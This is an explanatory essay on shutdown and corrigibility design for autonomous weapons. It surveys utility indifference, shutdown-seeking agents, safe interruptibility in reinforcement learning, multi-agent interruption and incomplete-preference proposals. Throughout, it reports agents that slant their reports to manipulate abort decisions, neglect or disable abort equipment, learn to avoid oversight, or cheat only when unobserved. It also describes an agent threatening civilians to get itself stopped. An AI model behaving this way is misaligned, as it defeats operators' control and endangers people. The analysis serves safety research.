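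A weapon that is indifferent to being stopped would neglect its abort link. It wouldn't avoid orders or change its plans when a reviewer raised the expected abort rate, so it would pass a test for evasion. But it would switch off its receiver whenever power ran short, fly with its antenna masked if that saved a little fuel, and release drones without checking their links. If keeping the link working takes no resources at all, the weapon has no preference either way and the link may survive by luck, so a short trial with fresh batteries is misleading. A better trial would make the link use a little power or fuel and check whether the weapon still maintains it.

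The remedy can be simple, though, because a weapon that is indifferent to its receiver has no incentive to get around a rule that protects the receiver. Designers can wire the receiver so that the planner cannot switch it off, or block the release of any drone that fails its link check. Soares and colleagues distrust penalties and bans of this kind, but here the rules only have to overcome convenience, whereas in an uncompensated aircraft they would have to overcome a constant incentive to escape aborts.

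### The weapon arranges its own aborts

The other failure comes from the "no order" condition in the formula. The compensated weapon maximises its average score over the cases in which no order comes, so it can raise that average by changing which cases those are.

Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss. An agent scores 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility is 5 if it only watches. It could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the average utility over unpressed cases is 10, and the compensation makes the pressed cases worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, as if committing to press the button after tails made tails less likely.

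Suppose the aircraft is sent to destroy a mobile launcher that is at the expected site half the time. Destroying it scores 10 and finding an empty site scores 0, so a mission with honest reporting is worth 5. Before it arrives, the aircraft could set its reporting so that an empty site triggers an alarming message, perhaps a warning of civilians nearby, and the operator aborts. Every mission without an abort order would then find a launcher and score 10, so the compensation for an abort would also be 10, and the plan would be worth 10. The aircraft would give up anything less than 5 points to set this up. It has to do so before it sees the site, because once it knows the site is empty, it expects to score 0 without an order, and an abort is worth no more than that.

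The incentive reverses when an abort order signals good news about the target. Suppose the site is equally likely to hold an ordinary launcher, worth 10, or a command vehicle, worth 30, and headquarters always stops attacks on command vehicles because it wants to capture them. If the aircraft reports honestly, the cases without an order contain only ordinary launchers, so the plan is worth 10. If it blurs the picture so that headquarters can't tell the two apart, no order comes and the plan is worth 20 on average. The aircraft therefore gains 10 by preventing the abort, even though compensation was supposed to remove any reason to do so.

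The symptom in a weapon would be slanted reporting. The weapon would send alarming messages when a mission was going badly, leading to quick aborts, and bland messages when a mission was going unusually well. Abort statistics alone wouldn't prove this, because a sensible commander would stop missions that were going badly even if the reports were accurate. An investigator would have to compare the weapon's messages to the operator with its sensor records.

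A weapon can legitimately cause an abort. An aircraft that truthfully reports an empty site will often cause one, and that is what the operator wants. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing shutdown requests altogether, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage one. For a weapon, a better test is whether it caused the abort honestly. Carey and Everitt (2023) had already made keeping the human informed a separate requirement.

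This failure requires a more capable weapon than the neglected receiver does, because the weapon has to predict how an operator will react to different reports and have some choice over what it sends. A system that writes summaries for a busy operator has much more opportunity to fail this way than an aircraft that only plans routes and transmits raw video.

### Armstrong's version and its distorted beliefs

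The one difference in Armstrong's 2015 version is that the agent compares a shutdown order that is received with one that is sent but blocked, whereas in Soares and colleagues' version it compares an order with no order. The signal passes through a chance event that extremely rarely blocks it, and the designers give every outcome in which the signal gets through the value it would have had if the signal had been blocked.

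That change removes the aircraft's incentive to arrange an abort over an empty site. The abort would have the same value as the mission with the signal blocked, which is 0 because the site would still be empty.

Soares and colleagues say this version also avoids the neglect of abort equipment. That is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's own account, in which the AI has no motive to protect the button's setup and may dismantle it for raw materials. Armstrong seems to be right, because an aircraft that acts as if every signal will be blocked has no reason to give up 0.1 for a receiver. He concludes that designers must combine indifference with more active measures.

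Both sides agree that the agent acts as if it held false beliefs and so takes bad gambles. Suppose flying without reserve fuel adds 0.1 to the value of a completed mission, but leaves the aircraft unable to reach base if the commander recalls it halfway. Even if commanders recall it on 40 missions in 100, the aircraft still leaves the reserve behind, and on those 40 missions it comes down before reaching base. Armstrong accepts that an indifferent agent will sacrifice anything it may value after the switch for a tiny gain before it, and calls this a feature of the setup that may still be undesirable.

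The deliberate chance event builds a fault into the abort circuit so that the mission score if no order comes can always be calculated. Without it, if the aircraft became certain that an order would come, for instance because a ceasefire starts at noon, that score would be an average over cases with probability zero, and calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. Armstrong warned about this in 2010 and recommended a physical source of randomness, such as a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed whatever the machine learns. A fault that blocks one order in a million would be far rarer than ordinary radio failure.

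Holtman's simulator reproduced the problem. Its agent often predicted the button press with certainty, which left Soares and colleagues' compensation term undefined. When Holtman set the undefined term to zero, the agent went back to lobbying for delay.

### Holtman's design

Holtman instead calculates the compensation when the button is pressed. The agent works out how much value it could still get from its current situation under its normal goal, then subtracts how much it could get from there under its shutdown goal. This calculation includes no average over cases in which the button was never pressed, so the agent has no such average to improve.

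The aircraft over the empty site can gain nothing more under its normal goal, so being stopped there is worth 0. With the prearranged alarm, the plan is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as an honest mission, and any utility lost to the alarm makes it worth less.

In the car factory, the agent with this compensation built petrol cars for six steps, accepted the press and switched to electric cars. It did so at every level of lobbying power in the comparison, even when one act of lobbying could move the press by five steps. Holtman also reran the example of the coin and the arm as a production gamble. Winning gave 20 cars instead of the normal 10, while losing gave none and set off an arm that pressed the button. With the compensation of Soares and colleagues, the agent gambled even when its chance of winning was 0.3. With Holtman's, it gambled only at even odds or better, as an agent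 that ignored the arm would.

The agent still built the arm whenever it took the gamble, because in that simulation the arm came with the bet at no loss to the agent. Since the agent is indifferent to being stopped, a small side benefit can lead it to press the button or disable it. In another run, Holtman let the agent do either as a side effect of its work. The agent left the button alone when tampering cut production by 1 per cent, but readily pressed or disabled it when that raised production by 1 per cent. Holtman advises building the machine so that tampering always involves some loss. For a weapon, that rules out any design in which switching off the abort receiver saves power.

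To keep the agent from neglecting its abort equipment, Holtman adds a large penalty, 10,000 in the simulations, whenever the agent could no longer achieve a minimum score under its shutdown goal. The penalty applies whether or not anyone presses the button, so it gives the agent no reason to hurry or delay the press. In one test, a fault was due to disable the electric line at step 10, and the agent could prevent it early on by giving up one car. Without the penalty, the agent let the fault happen, and soon after the switch to electric cars it could build nothing. With the penalty, it gave up the car and prevented the fault. For the patrol aircraft, the penalty would easily outweigh the 0.1 saved by switching off the receiver.

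The penalty gives the agent a reason to keep an activity stoppable only if the shutdown goal measures that activity. Given a choice between two equally expensive robot lines for petrol cars, one with a stop function and one without, the agent with the penalty built the one that could stop. But Holtman concedes that the agent would be indifferent to whether a line making only petrol engines could stop, because the shutdown goal counts finished cars. The military equivalent is a drone that finds targets for someone else's artillery. If U_S counts only the shots that the weapon and its drones fire, the weapon incurs no penalty for a spotter drone that keeps sending coordinates after the abort. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer helpers they can redirect, since their own plans may change. This is plausible for a factory, but a designer of single-use munitions cannot rely on it.

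Holtman objects that Soares and colleagues modelled the utility function as something outside the world that nothing could alter, so their agent had no reason to protect it. Holtman places the function inside the machine, where accidents and attackers can change it, and proves that an agent of this design has an incentive to preserve it, including the shutdown part. That incentive is limited. In one simulation, a visitor offered the agent extra petrol cars if it deleted its compensation term, and it refused four cars but accepted six. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the function, it took 5,006 cars to persuade the agent. But an agent with such a penalty may devote large resources to protecting itself from unlikely accidents, and it will give in to anyone who makes a faintly credible threat to alter its function. An armed aircraft with the same penalty could come to treat its own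 technicians as a hazard, so designers should be wary of copying this part.

The minus sign creates another problem. The compensation is larger when the agent's expected utility under the shutdown goal is lower, so the agent gains by lowering it. In one simulated world, the agent built a device that would wreck electric production if it detected that the pure shutdown goal was controlling the machine. The real agent always ran on the combined goal, so the device never went off, but its presence in the calculation raised the compensation. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage and removes it with a revised formula, whose proof needs fewer assumptions about the physical world. The proof still assumes that nothing in the environment can force the agent to lose its utility function.

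Even when the design works, it wastes effort. The simulated agent would spend the last step before the press improving a petrol line it would never use. A compensated aircraft would likewise keep manoeuvring for a 12:10 attack even when everyone knew that a ceasefire would begin at noon and its own planner had that information. Thorstad argues that technical answers to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax" in lost performance. This loss seems bearable for a weapon, because commanders can recall the aircraft at 11:30.

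Holtman says the paper closes the major open points left by Soares and colleagues, but *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem. Holtman's proofs cover utility maximisers that preserve their utility function, and the simulated agents had perfect foresight in a very small world. No simulation included a radio, an enemy or an operator whom the agent could mislead.

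Newer proposals have the same aim but don't combine everything into a single compensated sum. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent several utilities in strict order of rank, with the ordinary task last. One of the higher-ranked utilities covers the chance that a shutdown will succeed, and the paper proves that in a single decision the best policy leaves this chance unchanged. No gain on the mission can make up for a loss in a higher-ranked utility, so the aircraft would keep its receiver on whether that lowered its mission utility by 0.1 or by 5. The paper also proves that accepting correction and doing good are logically independent, so an aircraft could obey every abort order and still bomb the wrong building when no order came. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a conversion that can be applied to any goal. According to the paper, the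 conversion directly meets four of the five conditions of Soares and colleagues but needs an extension for the fifth, which concerns other agents and is the one that compensation fails.

### Weapons that seek to be stopped

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose machines whose only final goal is to be shut down. People keep shutdown out of the machine's reach and grant it in return for useful work. The goal is easier to define than human welfare, and a machine that has been shut down can do no further harm in pursuit of it. The goal also works as a tripwire. If the shutdown button is in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, a machine that secretly learns to hack will open the safe and switch itself off. Goldstein and Robinson also think this goal would be much easier to instil by training than the exact balance that utility indifference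 requires.

The standard objection is that the machine will manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this would be a safe way to fail. If a machine meant to draw cute animals draws disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, its owners switch it off and build a better version.

The reply fails for a weapon, because a weapon can alarm people most effectively by threatening them. Suppose an aircraft scores 10 for being shut down, less 1 for every hour it has to wait. Finishing its mission and flying home takes three hours, so that plan is worth 7. If it circles over a crowded market, the operator shuts it down within half an hour 80% of the time, and otherwise it reaches shutdown after four hours. That plan is worth 0.8 × 9.5 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.8. A strike aircraft has access to a bomb by design, and Goldstein and Robinson mention in a footnote that a machine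 with such access might decide that the best route to its goal is to destroy itself along with a large part of the population.

They also suggest a "slow shutdown", in which misbehaviour leads to a long period of near-inactivity before the machine gets what it seeks. Suppose every abort disarms the aircraft at once but delays its final shutdown to the fourth hour. Circling over the market is then worth 6 and finishing the mission 7, so the aircraft no longer gains by provoking an abort. But a genuine abort order is also worth only 6, so the aircraft has a reason to avoid it. To remove both incentives, the designers would have to set the delay so that an abort is worth exactly as much as finishing. Utility indifference is meant to calculate that balance, which changes whenever the mission does.

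Goldstein and Robinson also describe a more modest use, in which developers test their methods on shutdown-seeking machines but release only machines with other goals. A weapons developer could keep the shutdown-seeking aircraft in a simulator, unarmed and with volunteers as operators. The aircraft would search for ways to provoke an abort, and the developer would learn which false alarms fool operators before a fielded weapon had any reason to try them.

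## Safe interruptibility: training that does not teach the weapon to avoid aborts

A weapon that learns by trial and error may have a reward signal and a training history but no explicit utility function to which designers could add a compensating term, so they have to fix the problem in training.

Suppose testers fly an experimental aircraft over a range and abort any flight that strays towards a village. They intend the aborts only to protect the village. But aborted flights receive no reward, so if the testers can abort only the flights they see, the aircraft may learn to fly where they have a poor view.

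Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot with the same difficulty. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for staying inside to sort boxes and 1 for going outside to carry boxes in, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for outdoor work is therefore 0.5, less than for sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Nobody changed the reward function, but the interruptions became part of the task the robot was learning.

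### Interruptions as forced actions

Orseau and Armstrong move the interruption from the robot's environment, where it occurs in the rain example, into the robot's control software. A switch there replaces the action that the robot's policy picked with one from a different policy. The training record then looks as if the robot chose to turn back.

An interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function, I, gives the probability that an interruption should start in a given situation. It might be 1 whenever a digitally signed abort order has arrived.
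- The response probability, θ, is the chance that the agent responds when the initiation function calls for an interruption.
- The interruption policy determines what the agent does while interrupted, such as stopping or flying home.

At each step the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ × I, and otherwise follows its own policy, which Orseau and Armstrong call the base policy. They stress that θ is a parameter of the agent, not the chance that a person presses the button. It has to start below 1, because an agent that always turns back at the same place never finds out what lies beyond it. It then has to rise towards 1 so that the agent eventually responds to every interruption.

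An agent is safely interruptible if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, some sequence of θ rising to 1 makes the base policy as good in the long run as the best policy for a world without interruptions. The two policies are compared from the situations that the interrupted agent actually reaches, assuming no further interruptions. The difference between their values from those situations must shrink to zero over time. A weaker definition requires only that the average difference over time shrink to zero.

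A safely interruptible robot would therefore still go outside after a hundred rescues in the rain. The patrol aircraft would compare 10 with 9 and take the open route, no matter how often testers had aborted it there.

### One update by hand

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard learning algorithms that keep a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a. Each entry estimates the total reward from taking that action in that situation and continuing from there. After each step the algorithm moves one entry towards a new estimate, calculated from the reward r and the value of the next situation, s′. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves, and the discount γ sets how much later rewards count.

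| Algorithm | New value of Q(s, a) |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × the highest entry for s′] |
| Sarsa | (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × the entry for the action the agent actually takes in s′] |

Suppose the patrol aircraft has picked the open route at a fork, and that entry currently stands at 10. Further along it can press on, which has an entry of 10, or turn home, which has an entry of 0. The tester aborts the flight, and the override makes the aircraft turn home. Let α be 0.5, ignore discounting, and let the leg between the fork and this point earn nothing. The entry for choosing the open route becomes

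Q-learning: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 10) = 10

Sarsa: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 0) = 5

Q-learning updates toward the most the aircraft could have earned from that point, which is still 10. Sarsa updates toward the value of what the aircraft did next, which was to go home. If testers abort 40 flights in 100 and the learning rate shrinks over many flights, Sarsa's entry settles at 6. Its entry for the shadowed route settles at 8.1, so it chooses that route, as the uncompensated planner does.

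Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa fixes this with a small change. The update ignores the forced action and uses one drawn from the base policy instead. The base policy would have continued, so the update is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. The average target of a Q-learning update depends on the reward, on how the world responds to the action, and on the highest value in the table for the next situation, but not on how often somebody forced an action. Interruptions therefore change only which table entries the algorithm updates and how often. As long as it keeps updating every entry, the errors shrink until the table holds the right values. Sarsa's table also converges, but to the values for a world with interruptions.

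They also prove the weaker version for an idealised learner that can cope with any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No machine could run this learner, but the proof counts against the idea that a capable enough agent must end up resisting its off switch.

This depends on accurate records. If the software logs the action the aircraft proposed, pressing on, with the result of the action it was forced to take, Q-learning lowers the value of pressing on to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and the bias returns. The bias also returns if the simulator treats an abort as ending the mission with a value of 0, which is probably the most natural way to write a simulator.

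### What the proof assumes

Three of the proof's conditions are hard for a weapon to meet. The hardest is unlimited exploration, which requires the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely many times. Orseau and Armstrong give a schedule that achieves this. On the nth visit to a situation, the agent tries a random action with probability 1/√n and responds to interruptions with probability 1 − 1/√n. On the hundredth visit it would still ignore one abort in ten, which is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable over a live range.

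Even this schedule explores very slowly. Suppose there are four possible actions and testers abort every visit to some situation. The chance of trying a particular action that neither policy favours is then 1/(4n) on the nth visit. The agent can expect to try it once within about 30 visits, but ten times only after more than 10¹⁷. If testers insist on an immediate response from the start, as they should on a live range, the agent never tries that action, and its table entry keeps its initial value. If that value was 0, the aircraft will avoid the situation, and an investigator couldn't easily tell this from a learned aversion to aborts.

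The guarantee also holds only in the limit of infinitely many flights. Real training runs are finite, and the theorem gives no number of flights after which the remaining bias is small.

The last condition is that the agent can tell which of a finite number of situations it is in. An aircraft's sensors give it only a partial picture, and it stores its estimates in a neural network instead of a table, so what it learns from one valley changes its estimates for similar valleys. The testers may also see things the aircraft cannot. If they abort whenever a bus approaches and the aircraft can't detect buses, it completes attacks only when no bus is near, and it learns that continuing an attack is always fine.

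Developers can avoid much of this problem by training in simulation without any aborts and adding the override afterwards. Orseau and Armstrong note that an agent trained this way would be safely interruptible, and that the difficulty arises when the agent keeps learning while people interrupt it. This is the obvious first choice for a weapon that stops learning before it enters service. It works only if training never includes an abort, which rules out aborts during final tuning on live flights and automatic cut-offs in the simulator.

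### The off-switch test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of the problem. An agent on a grid earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point for every step. On the way it must cross a cell that, half the time, freezes it until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button off to one side disables the freezing. The direct path takes 8 steps and the route via the button takes 12, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the test.

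An uninterrupted run therefore scores 42 on the direct path and 38 by way of the button. With freezes included, the direct path averages 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29, so an agent that maximizes its score has an incentive to press the button.

Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly from the rewards it collects, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table, ignored the button, as the theory predicts. But Rainbow did so only after the researchers changed its code to learn from the action actually executed. They had also switched off a standard feature that uses the rewards of several consecutive steps in each update, because it makes the algorithm behave partly like Sarsa. A contractor who used the standard version of Rainbow could not count on the same result.

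Another of their grids shows what can go wrong when an agent ignores interference. On its way to the goal, the agent passes a flask of whisky worth 5 points, and drinking it makes most of the agent's later moves random. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the route to the goal as if its later moves would not be random. A version using Sarsa's update learned to walk around the flask.

### Which algorithms ignore an override

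Leike and colleagues attributed these results to the difference between off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another, and on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa, which learn about the policy they follow. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this distinction does not predict which algorithms ignore an override.

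A modified-action Markov decision process extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of situations, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. It adds a function that gives the probability that each action is executed, given the situation and the agent's policy. It can represent a tester's override, a damaged rudder, and a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent act.

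Whether an algorithm teaches the agent to avoid overrides depends on the equation it solves in the long run. Evolution strategies try out variations of a policy and keep those that score well, so they find whatever scores best with the overrides in place. Q-learning solves an equation in which the overrides do not appear. Sarsa learns to avoid situations where overrides lie ahead if its update uses the executed action. Safe Sarsa is also on-policy, but it ignores overrides because its update draws the next action from the agent's own policy.

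Langlois and Everitt ran all four on the off-switch grid and a smaller whisky grid:

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, next action from its own policy | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, executed next action | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Some runs of the second algorithm were still switching between strategies late in training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to a fixed learning rate, but it shows that a guarantee in the limit does not ensure stable behavior in finite training, even on a grid with a handful of cells.

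No algorithm in the table gets both columns right, because each either takes account of interference or does not. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can choose, case by case, which kind of interference the algorithm learns about. If the log records the action the agent proposed, Q-learning treats the interference as part of the environment and adapts to it. For a weapon, this suggests logging the proposed action when a rudder sticks and the executed action when a tester aborts, which requires the logging system to distinguish the two cases.

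In Langlois and Everitt's most instructive experiment, the agent could do a task for real or in simulation, and could do it honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Exploiting the flaw gave more reward in both places. Before allowing a real run, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy and forced an abort if it cheated in the simulation. The agent trained with Q-learning cheated in both places and was caught every time. The one trained with evolution strategies learned to behave in the simulation and cheat in the real task, which gave the most reward. Langlois and Everitt prefer the agent that gets caught because its failure shows the supervisor that the reward has a flaw, and an arms buyer should probably prefer it too.

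### Policy-gradient methods

Drones steer with continuous commands, and for those it is more common to learn a policy directly than to read one off a table of values, as Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Policy-gradient methods, which include A2C and the widely used PPO, do this by making an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. "Better than expected" has a number, the advantage, which in its simplest form is

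r + γ × v(s′) − v(s)

where v(s) is the estimated value of a situation. In most modern versions a second network, the critic, learns these values.

Suppose the patrol aircraft starts by taking each route half the time. With aborts in the training data, the critic learns that the open route is worth 6 and the shadowed route 8.1, so the fork is worth 7.05. The open route has an advantage of −1.05 and the shadowed route +1.05, so training makes the aircraft take the shadowed route more often. Without aborts, the open route would be worth 10, the shadowed route 9 and the fork 9.5, and training would make it take the open route more often.

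According to *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026), developers who let people override such a system typically skip the policy update at the overridden steps. Skipping those updates isn't enough to match the repair in Safe Sarsa. The aircraft learns nothing from the forced turn for home, but it made its own choice at the fork, and the advantage of that choice still includes the 6. To copy Safe Sarsa, developers would also have to cut the record at the override and let a critic trained only on unforced steps estimate the rest of the flight. In this example, that critic would value the open route at 10.

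This has not been proven to work in general. Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether methods that search directly for a policy could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, the ancestor of today's policy-gradient methods, on one artificial problem with three actions. REINFORCE behaved unlike any of the other algorithms they tested and scored slightly worse than Q-learning. They left the explanation to later work.

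Soft actor-critic, the method Ma and colleagues build on, looks more promising. It learns from stored experience, but it estimates the value of the next situation using an action drawn from its current policy, whatever action the stored flight recorded. In Langlois and Everitt's analysis, updates of this form ignore overrides. Ma and colleagues prove that their version still converges when a supervisor changes its actions, but they assume that the supervisor's interventions never make the result worse. An abort order usually lowers the mission's own score, so their theorem doesn't cover it.

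A larger obstacle is that most developers want their systems to learn from overrides. Markgraf and colleagues study safety filters, which replace a dangerous command with the nearest safe one. Developers can treat the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. Under mild assumptions, both approaches lead to the same optimal values once the filter's corrections are taken into account. Developers often add a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. Agents trained with this penalty often perform better, and Markgraf and colleagues cite quadrotor flights that confirmed this.

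Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, work with emergency stops, the closest thing in civilian robotics to an abort order. They describe training a policy to avoid interventions as a common approach, and their own algorithm gives a reward of −1 for each stop. They object to the usual method because a robot learns from a stop only what not to do. In one example, a supervisor stops a simulated lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground, and a lander trained only to avoid stops learns to stay away from the ground altogether. They fix this by keeping the new policy close to an earlier one that already contains some information about the task.

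Training a system to avoid interruptions is sensible for a robot arm that keeps hitting the table, but it would teach a weapon to avoid aborts. It might be possible to have the aircraft learn from a tester's stop that prevents a crash but not from a commander's stop for a ceasefire. But many aborts fall in between. If the commander stops an attack because the aircraft has mistaken a tractor for a launcher, the abort contains information the aircraft needs. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already written a correct reward, in which case the abort adds no information. Developers who cannot assume that should correct the reward or the target recogniser, without making the abort itself part of the reward.

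Overrides can also make a learner careless. Suppose the aircraft finds a doubtful target, and attacking it is equally likely to be right, worth 10, or wrong, worth −20. Without a supervisor, attacking has an expected value of −5, so the aircraft would break off, for 0. If a supervisor in training aborts every wrong attack at no penalty, attacking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and the aircraft learns to press on and rely on the supervisor to stop wrong attacks. When the radio fails, the supervisor can't abort them, and half of the attacks on such targets hit the wrong thing.

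*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), which covers automatic monitors that step in to prevent accidents, concludes that training with one always risks this kind of dependence. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a quadrotor controller trained with and without such a monitor. Without it, the interval the controller could leave between updates fell from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds, and one measure of how far the aircraft strayed rose from 2.33 to 6.99. The monitor clearly helped, and the controller had learned to use it.

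Interruptions can do harm even after training has ended. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone that navigates air traffic using a network with a memory. While a pilot or a collision-avoidance system overrides the network, its memory keeps filling with the results of manoeuvres it did not choose, and collisions became more likely after it regained control. They tested three redesigned networks that receive information about the interruption. The best had 74 per cent fewer of these collisions than the ordinary network and did no worse on flights without interruptions. Conrad and colleagues observe that research on safe interruptibility had studied interruptions during training but not this problem.

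This matters for a weapon whenever an order sends the aircraft elsewhere and then returns control to the learned policy, or when a commander withdraws an abort. However, a network that receives a signal when it is being overridden can more easily learn to predict overrides, so developers who adopt the redesign should be stricter about keeping aborts out of the reward.

### Several learners at once

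In a swarm, each drone can also learn from what happens when others are aborted. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in front, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam can no longer brake safely, although his own car would obey him at once. Drones in formation could likewise learn to fly too close together if that made an operator reluctant to turn one of them round.

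The single-agent definition of safe interruptibility compares the agent's policy with the best one, but in a group, the best policy for one member depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace this definition with two conditions. The group must keep exploring every combination of situation and action. The likelihood of interruptions must also not affect how an agent updates its estimates, given the situation, the action and the current estimates.

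Whether a group can meet these conditions depends on what its members observe. If every drone sees the actions of all the others and learns values for the combined action, an update rule like Q-learning's is enough, provided exploration continues. But six drones with four possible actions each have 4⁶ = 4,096 combined actions in every situation, and the number quadruples with each added drone.

Drones that learn only about their own actions are not safely interruptible, even with Q-learning. Suppose two drones score only if they pick the same target, and operators keep forcing one of them to the eastern target. The other drone learns that choosing the western target rarely earns a score. It can't tell whether this is due to its partner's interruptions or to chance, so the interruptions affect what it learns.

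El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by signalling to every learner when any member has been interrupted, so that all of them discard that step. The signal is easy to provide in a simulator, but discarding steps loses training data. If operators interrupt each drone independently on one step in ten, a swarm of six keeps 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent, of its experience, and a swarm of twenty keeps about 12 per cent.

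Discarding interrupted steps is also safe only if the interruption depends on the situation and the action, not on how the step turned out. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that if people interrupt only on arrival in one particular state, a learner that drops those steps concludes that it can never reach that state. Orseau and Armstrong had already warned that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias. If operators abort once they see a bus come into view, and those steps are dropped, the swarm would learn as if buses never appeared. The proofs cover learners that store their values in tables, and El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to later work.

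Meeting both conditions still would not settle what the other drones should do when one turns back. Suppose a commander aborts drone 3 because of the bus. The other five have learned to act as though nobody will interrupt them, and they find a valuable target that no drone is attacking. Sending drone 4 would be consistent with everything El Mhamdi and colleagues require. The swarm needs a separate rule that an abort applies to the target as well as the drone.

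### What the property leaves out

The definition of safe interruptibility assumes that the agent obeys. The override replaces the agent's action regardless of what the agent has learned, so obedience depends on the switch and its wiring. Safe interruptibility describes only what the agent learns from being overridden. If the switch failed, a safely interruptible aircraft would continue to its target despite an abort order.

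The training also does not teach the aircraft to preserve its ability to abort. Its policy is the best one for a world without interruptions, so it neglects its abort receiver and reserve fuel, as the compensated planner does, and gains nothing by reporting a broken receiver. Orseau and Armstrong note that their method may be wrong for scheduled interruptions, because people want the agent to prepare for those. It may therefore be wrong for a ceasefire set to begin at noon.

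When the work appeared, MIRI, a Berkeley research institute with which Armstrong was affiliated, described it as an attempt to formalise one piece of corrigibility. MIRI said that utility indifference deals with people changing an agent's goals, while safe interruptibility deals with people changing its day-to-day behaviour.

"Interruptibility" has since acquired a broader meaning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it to mean that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. It advises developers to build those means outside the agent's reasoning. A weapon trained with a method that Orseau and Armstrong proved safely interruptible could still fail this definition, so a contract that uses the word must define it.

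## Incomplete preferences: making the weapon neutral about when it is stopped

Utility indifference keeps the value of stopping equal to the value of carrying on, and the planner has to recalculate the balance whenever the mission changes. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes an agent that never weighs the two against each other. He offers it as a third line of defence, for cases where developers have failed both to give an agent the right goals and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

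### The knife edge

Thornley starts from two theorems. Soares and colleagues proved the first, which is behind the patrol aircraft's threshold of 7. Thornley proved the second in 2024, and Thorstad restates it. The second theorem is about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, lower the chance that it is pressed, or raise that chance. The agent always lowers the chance if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, and always raises it if it prefers what it expects after a press. The proof uses six assumptions. Most are common in decision theory, such as that preferences are transitive and that a higher chance of a better outcome is better. A more debatable one is that the agent does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

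Only an exact tie avoids both results, and any change in the mission's value can break it, as with the fixed reward for an abort. Thornley drops the assumption, made by both theorems, that the agent's preferences are complete. Completeness roughly means that any tie breaks as soon as one option gets slightly better.

### Options that one score cannot rank

In Thornley's example, he visits an ice-cream shop on Monday and picks at random between pistachio and mint. On Tuesday the shop has mint with chocolate chips, and he picks at random between that and pistachio. On Wednesday the pistachio has run out, and he always takes the mint with chips over the plain mint. No set of scores for the flavours reproduces these choices, because if pistachio scored the same as each kind of mint, the two mints would have to score the same as each other.

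These preferences are incomplete but not strange. Thornley's lack of preference has a limit, because he would always take the pistachio if the shop put raisins in the mint. The agent he proposes has no such limit. The patrol aircraft would have no preference between a run that ends early and a full run, whether the full run is worth 10, 16 or 1,000, although it would always choose a full run worth 16 over one worth 10.

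"Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it when offered the two, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) then has two parts:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of runs that end after the same length of time.
- It has no preference between any two runs that end after different lengths of time.

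The first part does not specify which runs the agent should prefer. Thornley's argument about shutdown is meant to work even for an agent that cares only about making paperclips.

### From POST to Neutrality+

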